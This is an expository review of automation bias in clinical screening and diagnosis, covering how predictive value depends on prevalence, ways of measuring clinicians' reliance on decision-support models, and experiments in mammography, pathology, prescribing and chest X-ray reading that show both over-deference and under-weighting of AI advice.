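# Automation bias and clinician reliance on decision-support models used repeatedly during screening

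## Screening, model probabilities and the meaning of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, which leads users to make errors they would not have made alone. Psychologists first described it in aviation in the 1990s. It has become a problem in medicine because clinicians who screen for early disease now often use a decision-support model, which is software that takes information about a patient (age, symptoms, test results, sometimes an image) and returns a probability of disease or a list of possible diagnoses. The clinician still makes the decision. Research on automation bias studies the difference between how much weight clinicians give the model's output and how much is statistically justified.

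### Screening and diagnosis

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who have a disease without knowing it, whereas diagnosis starts from a patient's complaint. The same kind of test can serve both purposes under different rules. Bowel screening programmes post kits to healthy people to check for hidden blood in a stool sample, and family doctors in Scotland order a similar test, called qFIT, for patients with bowel symptoms. NHS Scotland's *Colorectal cancer* tells those doctors not to use qFIT on anyone without such symptoms. For patients with symptoms, a result above 10 is grounds for urgent referral under NHS Scotland's *Lower Gastrointestinal Cancer* guideline.

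Disease is much rarer among people who feel well, and it can look different in them, so a model that works in a clinic may not work in a screening programme. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) expected this problem with a program that had learned to recognise skin cancer from pictures of lesions biopsied in a clinic, because both the lesions and the patients' risks are different in the general population.

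### What a flag is worth

A model's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Researchers calculate both from people whose true disease status they already know, whereas a clinician sees a flag and has to judge how likely the patient is to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all those tested who have the disease.

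Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 60 of them have the disease. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 54 of the 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, which is 497.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

About 10% of the flags (54 of 551) are correct, and an unflagged person has only about a 1 in 1,575 chance of having the disease. In a specialist clinic where 6% of patients have the disease instead of 0.6%, the same model would flag 540 ill people and 470 healthy ones in every 10,000, so more than half of its flags would be correct. A clinician who moves from the clinic to the screening programme and still treats a flag as probable disease will be wrong about nine times in ten. A clinician who learns to dismiss flags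 because most are false will miss the 54 real cases among the 551.

Most models produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which a patient goes on to recall, referral or further tests. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people, so the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is and how bad a false alarm is. Challen and colleagues point out that dermatologists over-diagnose malignant moles because they err on the side of caution, which lowers their measured accuracy even though it is safer. This matters for judging reliance because a clinician who acts against a model may accept its probability entirely but have a different threshold.

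### A GP with a risk calculator

Symptoms are poor guides for a general practitioner (GP) trying to judge whether a patient has bowel cancer. Medical Xpress (2009) reported a general practice study in which constipation, diarrhoea, abdominal pain and weight loss each had a predictive value below 1.5%. Risk calculators were meant to help by combining several weak signs. One of them, QCancer, from the University of Nottingham, uses seven risk factors for women and nine for men. Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer risk calculator could help doctors diagnose the disease* (2012) described its first independent evaluation, on 2.1 million patients with more than 3,700 bowel cancers among them. QCancer identified nearly three quarters of the cancers, whereas rectal bleeding alone identified 34% of those in women and 40% of those in men. The three-quarters figure is QCancer's sensitivity, however,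 and the arithmetic above shows that sensitivity alone does not establish how likely a patient with a high score is to have cancer.

A GP will usually use such a calculator more than once per patient. Skyline's *Colorectal Cancer Calculator* takes the latest data from the patient's record and lets the user add more. For example, a man of 61 might have abdominal pain (the percentages here are invented). The GP enters the pain and reads a risk of 1%. That is low, but it prompts the GP to ask about bowel habit, and the man says his stools have been loose for six weeks. The GP enters this and reads 2.5%. The GP then carries out an examination and orders blood tests, which NHS Scotland recommends for everyone with suspicious symptoms, partly to find iron deficiency and a raised platelet count. Some days later, the results show iron deficiency. The GP enters this, reads 6%, and refers the man.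 Staged information gathering means collecting history, examination findings and test results in steps like these, after each of which the clinician may return to the model.

Strictly speaking, this is diagnosis, because the man has a symptom. But disease is rare among such patients, and the GP makes the same decision that a screening programme makes thousands of times: whether to refer someone for the test that can confirm or rule out disease.

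The sequence is harder to interpret than a single reading for two reasons. First, every value except age is optional in the Skyline calculator, and the program treats any symptom that hasn't been entered as absent. The initial 1% was therefore the figure for a man with normal bowels, although nobody had yet established that his were normal. Second, the GP knew about the pain, the loose stools and the iron deficiency before the calculator processed them, so the 6% was only partly new information. Signal dependence neglect means treating the model's output and one's own judgement as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same information.

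Repeated use also takes time. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* (2025) found that, in 13 English practices, consultations with an electronic cancer risk tool ran about four minutes longer than those without, after adjustment for other differences, although whole consulting sessions did not run longer. GPs interviewed for *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (2025) liked the idea of the tools, but said that consultations became more complex and that they felt less free in what they said to patients and what they decided. A doctor in that position has reason either to accept the tool's number and move on or to ignore it.

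### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias in 1996, while studying automated flight systems. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and defined the bias as the result of using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors.

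The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is missing something because the model did not flag it, as when the calculator shows a low risk and the GP does not follow up an abnormal blood count that would otherwise have led to a phone call. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the GP refers a patient because of a high score that came from a mistaken entry in the record, even though the correct result is on the same screen.

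In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka described an experiment that separates automation bias from ordinary inattention. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to steer while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the other group. An aid can therefore raise total accuracy while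 causing automation bias, which is one reason people disagree about whether the same system is safe.

Medicine took up the idea later. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, still used the definitions of the two errors from an early medical review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence again in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer is laborious. Human-factors researchers had held that it appears only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had reported a statistical test of the bias against a control condition, without which nobody can tell how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

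*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the control condition matters when measuring automation bias. In the experiment, 120 senior medical students prescribed for nine fictional patients, each with one seriously unsafe drug on the list. The software gave correct alerts for a third of the cases. For another third, it gave no alert for the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. The remaining cases had no alerts at all. Students missed the unsafe drug in 78% of the cases with incorrect alerts and 49% of those with no alerts. The automation bias is the difference, 29 percentage points. The gap was wider for commission errors: students left out a safe drug in 64% of cases after a false alarm and in 7% without alerts. Correct alerts reduced the rate of missed unsafe drugs to 8%. If those rates held, the software would have to fail on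 more than half of the unsafe drugs before students missed more with it than without it, though presumably they would stop trusting it well before that.

Complacency is a related idea that concerns attention. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe it as wrongly assuming that an automated system is running smoothly and therefore failing to watch for problems. Challen and colleagues add that people catch the fewest errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is ending. Writers do not distinguish complacency from automation bias very well, but the two can occur separately. A GP who no longer looks at the blood results is complacent, while another may see that the results contradict the score and follow the score anyway. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all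 the information they needed to reject it.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because they think it misdescribes the diverse causes of these errors and leads organisations to adopt training and new procedures that address only some of them. The objection seems fair, since a GP may miss a cancer after a low score either because they trusted the score too much or because the score moved the patient down a list and left less time for the history.

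### When following the model is right

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is hard to practise because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the model is right. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. The system gives condition A a probability of 76%, condition B 13%, and a range of rarer conditions 11% in total. The doctor treats for A, but the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues call the advice wrong, but they doubt that the doctor was negligent in following it, since overruling such a system may feel like overruling a senior colleague.

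The probability was accurate if 76 of every 100 such patients have condition A, and this patient was simply among the other 24. The doctor may have used the wrong threshold, by starting a treatment that is risky for some of those 24 without checking whether this patient was one of them. Likewise, the GP's calculator was not wrong to give 2% to a man who turned out to have cancer if 2 in 100 men like him have it. Judging a probability requires the outcomes of many patients, whereas a flag can be judged against the outcome of one. Experimenters mostly avoid this difficulty by planting advice they know to be false, which gives clear results but makes the cases somewhat artificial.

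### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the switching rate. The clinician records an answer, sees the model's, and answers again. The researcher then calculates the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician switched to the model's answer. In a doctoral thesis on GPs' use of decision support, Goddard used switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one as the main sign of automation bias. This restriction matters because a switching rate of 60% is too high if the model is usually wrong in those disagreements and too low if it is nearly always right.

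Where the answers are probabilities, researchers can measure the share of the distance that the clinician moves towards the model:

share = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

A GP who starts at 2%, sees the model's estimate of 6% and settles on 3% has moved a quarter of the way to the model's figure. On this measure, zero means that the GP ignored the model, and one means that the GP adopted its figure. The result depends on the scale, since the same move is 36% of the way in log-odds, a transformation of probability on which independent pieces of evidence add. The measure cannot be used when the two estimates agree from the start. It also needs a clinician-first workflow, in which the clinician commits to a judgement before seeing the output, because a model-first workflow shows the output at once and so provides no earlier estimate to compare.

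A third approach, which Goddard also describes, compares users' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Experiments on mammogram reading have used it, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from one of them. This approach fits the definition of automation bias most closely when it includes a control group that works without the model, because it then shows how much right advice improves accuracy and how much wrong advice reduces it.

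All three measures suit a single consultation better than a series. By the time the GP reads 6%, their own estimate already reflects the earlier readings of 1% and 2.5%, as well as the blood result that changed the calculator's output. To separate these influences, an experimenter would have to record the GP's judgement before and after each reading, and few doctors work that way.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from such measurements. Some hold that clinicians defer too much. If so, whenever the model is wrong, their accuracy should fall well below what they achieve without it. Others hold that clinicians show automation neglect, meaning that they give the model's output less weight than their own evidence. In that case, they should adjust their judgements too little towards those of a model that is more accurate than they are. A third group blames the way work is divided between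 clinician and model. If they are right, the same clinicians should rely on the model too much in some tasks and too little in others, and reassigning the work should help more than telling them to trust the model more or less.

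## The view that clinicians defer too much to the model

Hospitals and screening programmes usually leave the final decision to a clinician, partly in the hope that the clinician will catch the model's mistakes. People who think that clinicians defer too much doubt that this works. They argue that clinicians get used to agreeing with a model that is usually right. Agreement does no harm while the model is right, so nobody notices that the clinicians have stopped checking. When the model is wrong, they go along with it even where they would have reached the right answer alone, so the human check fails in the cases that need it. Such failures are hard to notice in screening, because a patient whose cancer was missed goes home reassured and the error may not be discovered for years.

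Testing this requires a comparison with clinicians who work unaided, and not every experiment that seems to support the view includes one.

### Accuracy under wrong advice

The most dramatic numbers come from a 2023 breast radiology study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram was shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

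Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong, or in only two or three of the 12 misleading cases. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better, falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, but there were only five in that group. They averaged more than 15 years' practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, a commission error that can send a healthy woman for tests she doesn't need.

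These figures compare readers' scores with right and wrong suggestions, but not with their scores when reading unaided. Part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may therefore reflect help from right suggestions. If, hypothetically, they would have scored 50% alone, right advice raised their score by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount. If they would have scored 25% alone, wrong advice lowered their score by only about 5 points. An unaided score that low seems unlikely for qualified readers of ordinary mammograms, but the experiment does not exclude it.

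In a lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model, and were clearly more accurate with it. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them (78%). That rate can overstate deference, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong, a tenth of the cases in which the model erred.

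The same numbers can also support the worry that clinicians defer too much. The pathologists' unaided diagnosis was wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases, so there were at most 39 correct diagnoses that wrong advice could spoil. It spoiled 12 of them, or at least three in ten. The model did little damage overall because it rarely erred and because, when it did, the pathologists' unaided diagnosis was usually wrong too.

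### Comparisons with unaided clinicians

The best evidence that missing advice harms screening readers comes from an eye-tracking experiment in England, *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026). Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The software displayed any region that scored 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

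The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. The set contained 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something suspicious, alongside 26 cancers that it marked correctly and only six healthy women whom it correctly left unmarked. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. These are omission errors in the strict sense, because the same readers had found more of the same cancers without AI six weeks earlier. Any memory of the first round should have helped them in the second.

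The results for false alarms went the other way. Among healthy women in whom the software marked something, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. It should have fallen if readers simply did what the software suggested. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software displayed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false lesion on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, or perhaps they stopped marking places that the software had not marked.

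Both results could also have arisen because readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whatever the software displayed. The design cannot fully rule this out because every reader worked without AI first. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the software was wrong. This counts against the explanation, since a general change of habit should have affected the other cases too. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested a single vendor's product on readers with little experience of using AI.

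Other experiments that compared clinicians with and without AI had similar results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. They were significantly less accurate with an inaccurate AI than on their own. Unlike the mammogram readers, they made more errors in both directions, treating more patients who did not need it and failing to treat more who did.

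The students in the electronic prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also erred in both directions, which is more striking given their instructions. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, asked them to double-check every time, and told them to trust the built-in drug reference if it disagreed with an alert. Students could check the reference from the alert itself in a few clicks, which is much easier than judging whether a faint shadow on a mammogram is cancer.

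*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports much smaller effects. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement in 7% of cases. The experts' estimates also moved moderately towards the AI's figure. Anyone who quotes the drop to 20% in the mammography experiment as the size of automation bias should have to explain why the 7% rate is so much lower. Some of the difference is surely arithmetical, since the 7% rate counts only changes from right to wrong and leaves out every case the clinician would have got wrong anyway.

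### Experience and training

Experience seems to reduce deference but does not eliminate it. In the mammography experiment, less experienced readers deferred more, and Aubreville found that experts with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI. But the English screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many cancers that they had found when reading unaided. Experience may help less when the model marks nothing than when it makes a wrong suggestion, because the reader has no suggestion to reject.

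The sharpest contrast between beginners and trained clinicians comes from a very small study of autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their own software, which reads a child's clinical notes, underlines the sentences that match the official diagnostic criteria, and suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of them still in training, each read four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. The software was wrong on two of the study's eight cases.

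Clinicians using the software were correct in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when it was right and 4 of 10 (40%) when it was wrong, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among trainees, accuracy fell from 11 of 16 to 0 of 4. Trained clinicians were correct in 9 of 16 decisions when the software was right and 4 of 6 when it was wrong, so they did not visibly defer to it. This difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on the ten decisions made when the software was wrong, and a couple of different answers could have removed it.

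The study also compared overall accuracy with the software (57%) and without it (67%), and chance could again explain the difference. In one case, the notes on a child whom the researchers called River still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that River had autism. The software suggested that River did not. Four of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion got the case wrong despite that sentence, but so did three of the six who read the same notes without the software, so the errors are not clear evidence of deference.

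The software may have made clinicians more confident. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), they averaged 1.33 with it and 1.09 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were no less confident when it was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31). If this holds up in larger studies, it would weaken any safeguard that relies on clinicians asking for a second opinion when they feel unsure.

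*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, then a current model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

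The trial scored physicians' reasoning as well as their answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's public registration, describes how physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three other physicians marked the responses without knowing which group each came from. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

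The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on someone who reads it. The planned comparison covered all six cases, but in three of them both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, it was about 28 points there. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the difference in those three cases was closer to 40 points among those who consulted it.

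However, like the mammography experiment of 2023, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would still have had no help with those cases, while physicians in the other group had good advice on every case, so some of the difference between the groups comes from that missing advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so although the course did not prevent the effect, it may have reduced it, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied to the trial with an argument about how physicians and models share the work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a further safeguard.

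### How a wrong model might win agreement

The simplest proposed explanation is that clinicians search less when a model has already searched. Taib and colleagues found that, on the cancers the software missed, readers made fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with AI, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without it. They interpreted this as "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". On the false alarms, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56.

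Searching less can sometimes help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, while spending more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported that this experiment involved 12 radiologists, 150 mammograms and a different commercial product, and that total reading time hardly changed. Concentrating on suspicious areas made these readers more accurate, but it would also make them miss a cancer in an area that the software had left unmarked. Readers probably cannot keep the benefit without some of this risk unless they read every image twice.

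The changes in gaze in the English experiment were also tiny. A difference of 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, yet the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found before. The reduction in searching seems too small to explain the whole loss, unless the missing fixations were the ones that would have found the cancers. The readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

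A clinician may open the drug reference, read the entry that contradicts the alert, and still not take it in. Psychologists call this looking without seeing. Lyell and colleagues connect it with inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. On this account, the clinician misses the contradiction because they have already accepted the alert. Requiring clinicians to open the evidence should help if they err by skipping it, but if they read it in the light of the model's answer, the extra step will add time and may change little. Both kinds of error seem to happen. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people who check more make fewer commission errors on average, although checking does not protect everyone.

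Another explanation is that a run of correct outputs builds clinicians' trust in the model. The 2023 mammography experiment opened with ten correct suggestions for this reason. In an editorial on the eye-tracking experiment that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers may overlook a change in performance after a software update if they are used to good performance. Challen and colleagues hold that people catch the fewest errors in reliable systems. If so, improving the model would make each remaining error more dangerous.

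None of the clinical experiments here isolates the effect of an early run of correct suggestions. Every radiologist in the 2023 experiment saw the ten correct suggestions first, so there was no comparison group. Average reading time fell over the session, which could be a sign of growing trust, but people also get faster with practice. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to show some readers early errors and others only correct suggestions at first, then compare how both groups handle the same wrong suggestion later.

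Clinicians may also follow wrong advice because they think the system knows better than they do, a reason listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This deference may have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. If the label makes no difference, practice in weighing advice from any source may help more than warnings about the particular weaknesses of AI.

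Time pressure is also commonly suspected of increasing automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Aubreville found that it did not make experts overturn correct judgements more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases increased automation bias. However, students working without alerts found the complicated cases hardly more difficult, so the experiment was a weak test of the effect of complexity.

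### Planted errors and real ones

The experiments differ in what they compare, how often the tool was wrong, and whether clinicians could encounter the same tool outside a laboratory.

| Study | Unaided comparison | How often the tool was wrong | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | None | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | Simulated suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | Same readers, same mammograms | 28 of 60 mammograms | Commercial product |
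| Qazi and colleagues | None | 3 of 6 cases | Real model with planted errors |
| Leroy and colleagues | Same cases, other clinicians | 2 of 8 cases | Working research software |
| Lyell and colleagues | Same students, other cases | Half of the cases with alerts | Simulated alerts |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Same pathologists, same cases | 120 of 5,264 readings | Working research model |

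Except in the lung pathology trial, the tools were wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a screening programme. Researchers use these high error rates because, with realistic ones, ten readers would need thousands of mammograms before they met enough errors to analyse. The total number of mistakes in these experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate the number in practice.

It is less clear how the high error rates distort responses to a single wrong suggestion. Participants who meet errors in a quarter or half of the cases can easily notice that the tool is unreliable and become wary. If they still follow it, clinicians whose tool errs once in 50 cases might follow it more readily. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so some may check less carefully than they would at work. Both effects are plausible, and these experiments cannot show which is larger.

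A model can do more good than harm even when clinicians defer to it strongly. In the earlier example, 60 of the 10,000 people screened have the disease, and the model flags 54 of them and misses six. If clinicians responded to those six as the English readers did, they would find about four without the model and about two with it, so deference would make them miss two more cases. The model would make up for that by helping them find two more of the 54 it flags, an improvement of less than four percentage points. The real figures will differ, since the readers' results come from a set of cases that the researchers chose for its errors, but the proportions explain why a programme can find more cancers after adopting a tool that also makes its readers less watchful.

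Those who worry about deference can accept this sum. They object that the clinicians were able to find the two lost cases, and that these losses will never show up if the programme counts only its total detections.

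## The view that clinicians give the model too little weight

The opposite complaint is that clinicians make too little use of what a model can offer. A model that is more accurate than most of its users should make them more accurate, but in several experiments they hardly improved. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a large language model scored 76% on written cases and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. Models have improved since then, but physicians who disregard a model's answers won't benefit from the improvement.

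It is harder to show that clinicians give a model too little weight than that they give it too much. Researchers can detect excessive deference by having the model give a wrong answer and seeing which clinicians follow it. To show that a clinician responded too little, they have to know how much the clinician should have revised their judgment. That depends on how accurate the clinician and the model are, and on how much of the model's evidence the clinician had already taken into account.

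### An AI that beat most of its users

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this question with 227 professional radiologists. Most read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities for a list of findings and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and a recommendation about treatment or follow-up.

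The AI was CheXpert, an academic program that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and uses only the image. The researchers told the radiologists this, described its accuracy, and showed them 50 example cases with its output. CheXpert dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023, so the experiment is a poor guide to how accurate X-ray software is now. It is more useful as evidence of how radiologists combine an outside probability estimate with their own.

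For that purpose, 68 of the radiologists matter most, because they judged the same patients with and without the AI. The 33 in Vietnam read each of 60 cases four times, once with each combination of information, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

No test can confirm or rule out most of these findings, so the researchers asked a panel of five experienced chest radiologists to read every case. They counted a finding as present if the probabilities the panel gave averaged above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

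By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that made the best use of both the AI's probability and a radiologist's would have beaten 86% of them, so each probability contained useful information that the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. They did take the AI into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and they spent about 4% longer on each case. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

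*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a later analysis, reports a similar result for a wider range of findings. In the data on all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

The 78% figure is less secure than the flat average. When the researchers replaced the expert panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those other participants had seen the clinical history. The main results on the effects of showing radiologists the AI's output held up after this change. But if the AI was about as good as a typical radiologist, the complaint that radiologists gave it too little weight is weaker. It still has some force, because even an equally good second opinion deserves a fair amount of weight if it rests on different evidence.

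### Gains and losses behind the flat average

Radiologists became more accurate with the AI's help when it gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists had themselves been unsure, and reduced it when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

Radiologists did worse with an uncertain reading from the AI than with no reading at all. This is surprising because someone who weighs evidence correctly cannot do worse on average for having more of it, since they can always disregard it. Paying too little attention to the AI would explain small gains or none, but not these losses.

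### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to their probabilities. It adds up the evidence in log-odds:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The radiologist's own log-odds come from the probability they gave without the AI. In the simplest version of the equation, the evidence from the AI is the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of the base rate (prevalence). This subtraction avoids counting the base rate twice, since the radiologist's estimate already allows for how common the finding is. If the AI's probability equals the base rate, its evidence is zero, because its output does not distinguish this patient from any other.

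The radiologist gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to their own. If both weights are 1, the radiologist takes each source at face value. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist shows automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" for the reverse, when b is larger than d. This is narrower than the psychologists' definition, which concerns the errors that result.

They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which means the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own evidence nearly nine tenths.

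The simplest version treats the AI's output as if it had nothing in common with the radiologist's reading. The researchers also tried two versions that count only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knew, as a careful user should. The simplest version fitted the radiologists' answers far better than either. The radiologists were therefore making a second mistake, signal dependence neglect, even though the researchers had told them that the AI used the same X-ray. Across the three versions, b ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 but was always well below d, so all three show automation neglect, though to different degrees.

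### A worked example

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at a patient's X-ray and estimates a 20% probability that the patient has it. The AI's estimate is 80%.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.197 |
| Radiologist alone | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.386 |
| AI | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.386 |

The evidence from the AI is 1.386 − (−2.197) = 3.583. With full weight on both sides, the final log-odds are 3.583 − 1.386 = 2.197, a probability of 90%. This is higher than either estimate because both are above the base rate. If the two estimates were independent, the patient would have two separate reasons to be at more than average risk.

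With the estimated weights, the calculation is 0.26 × 3.583 + 0.88 × (−1.386) = −0.288, or about 43%. The radiologist and the AI had both looked at the same image, so the 47-point gap between 43% and 90% can't all be attributed to automation neglect. The radiologist should have said 90% only if the two had used entirely different evidence.

The radiologist's evidence multiplied the base-rate odds by 2.25 (from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 4), and the AI's evidence multiplied them by 36. If both relied partly on the same shadow on the lung, multiplying the base-rate odds by both 2.25 and 36 counts that shadow twice. The correct calculation also divides once by the factor for the shadow alone.

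| Evidence that both used | Factor counted twice | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% |
| All of the radiologist's evidence | 2.25 | 80% |
| A shadow that raises the odds ninefold | 9 | 50% |
| All of the AI's evidence | 36 | 20% |

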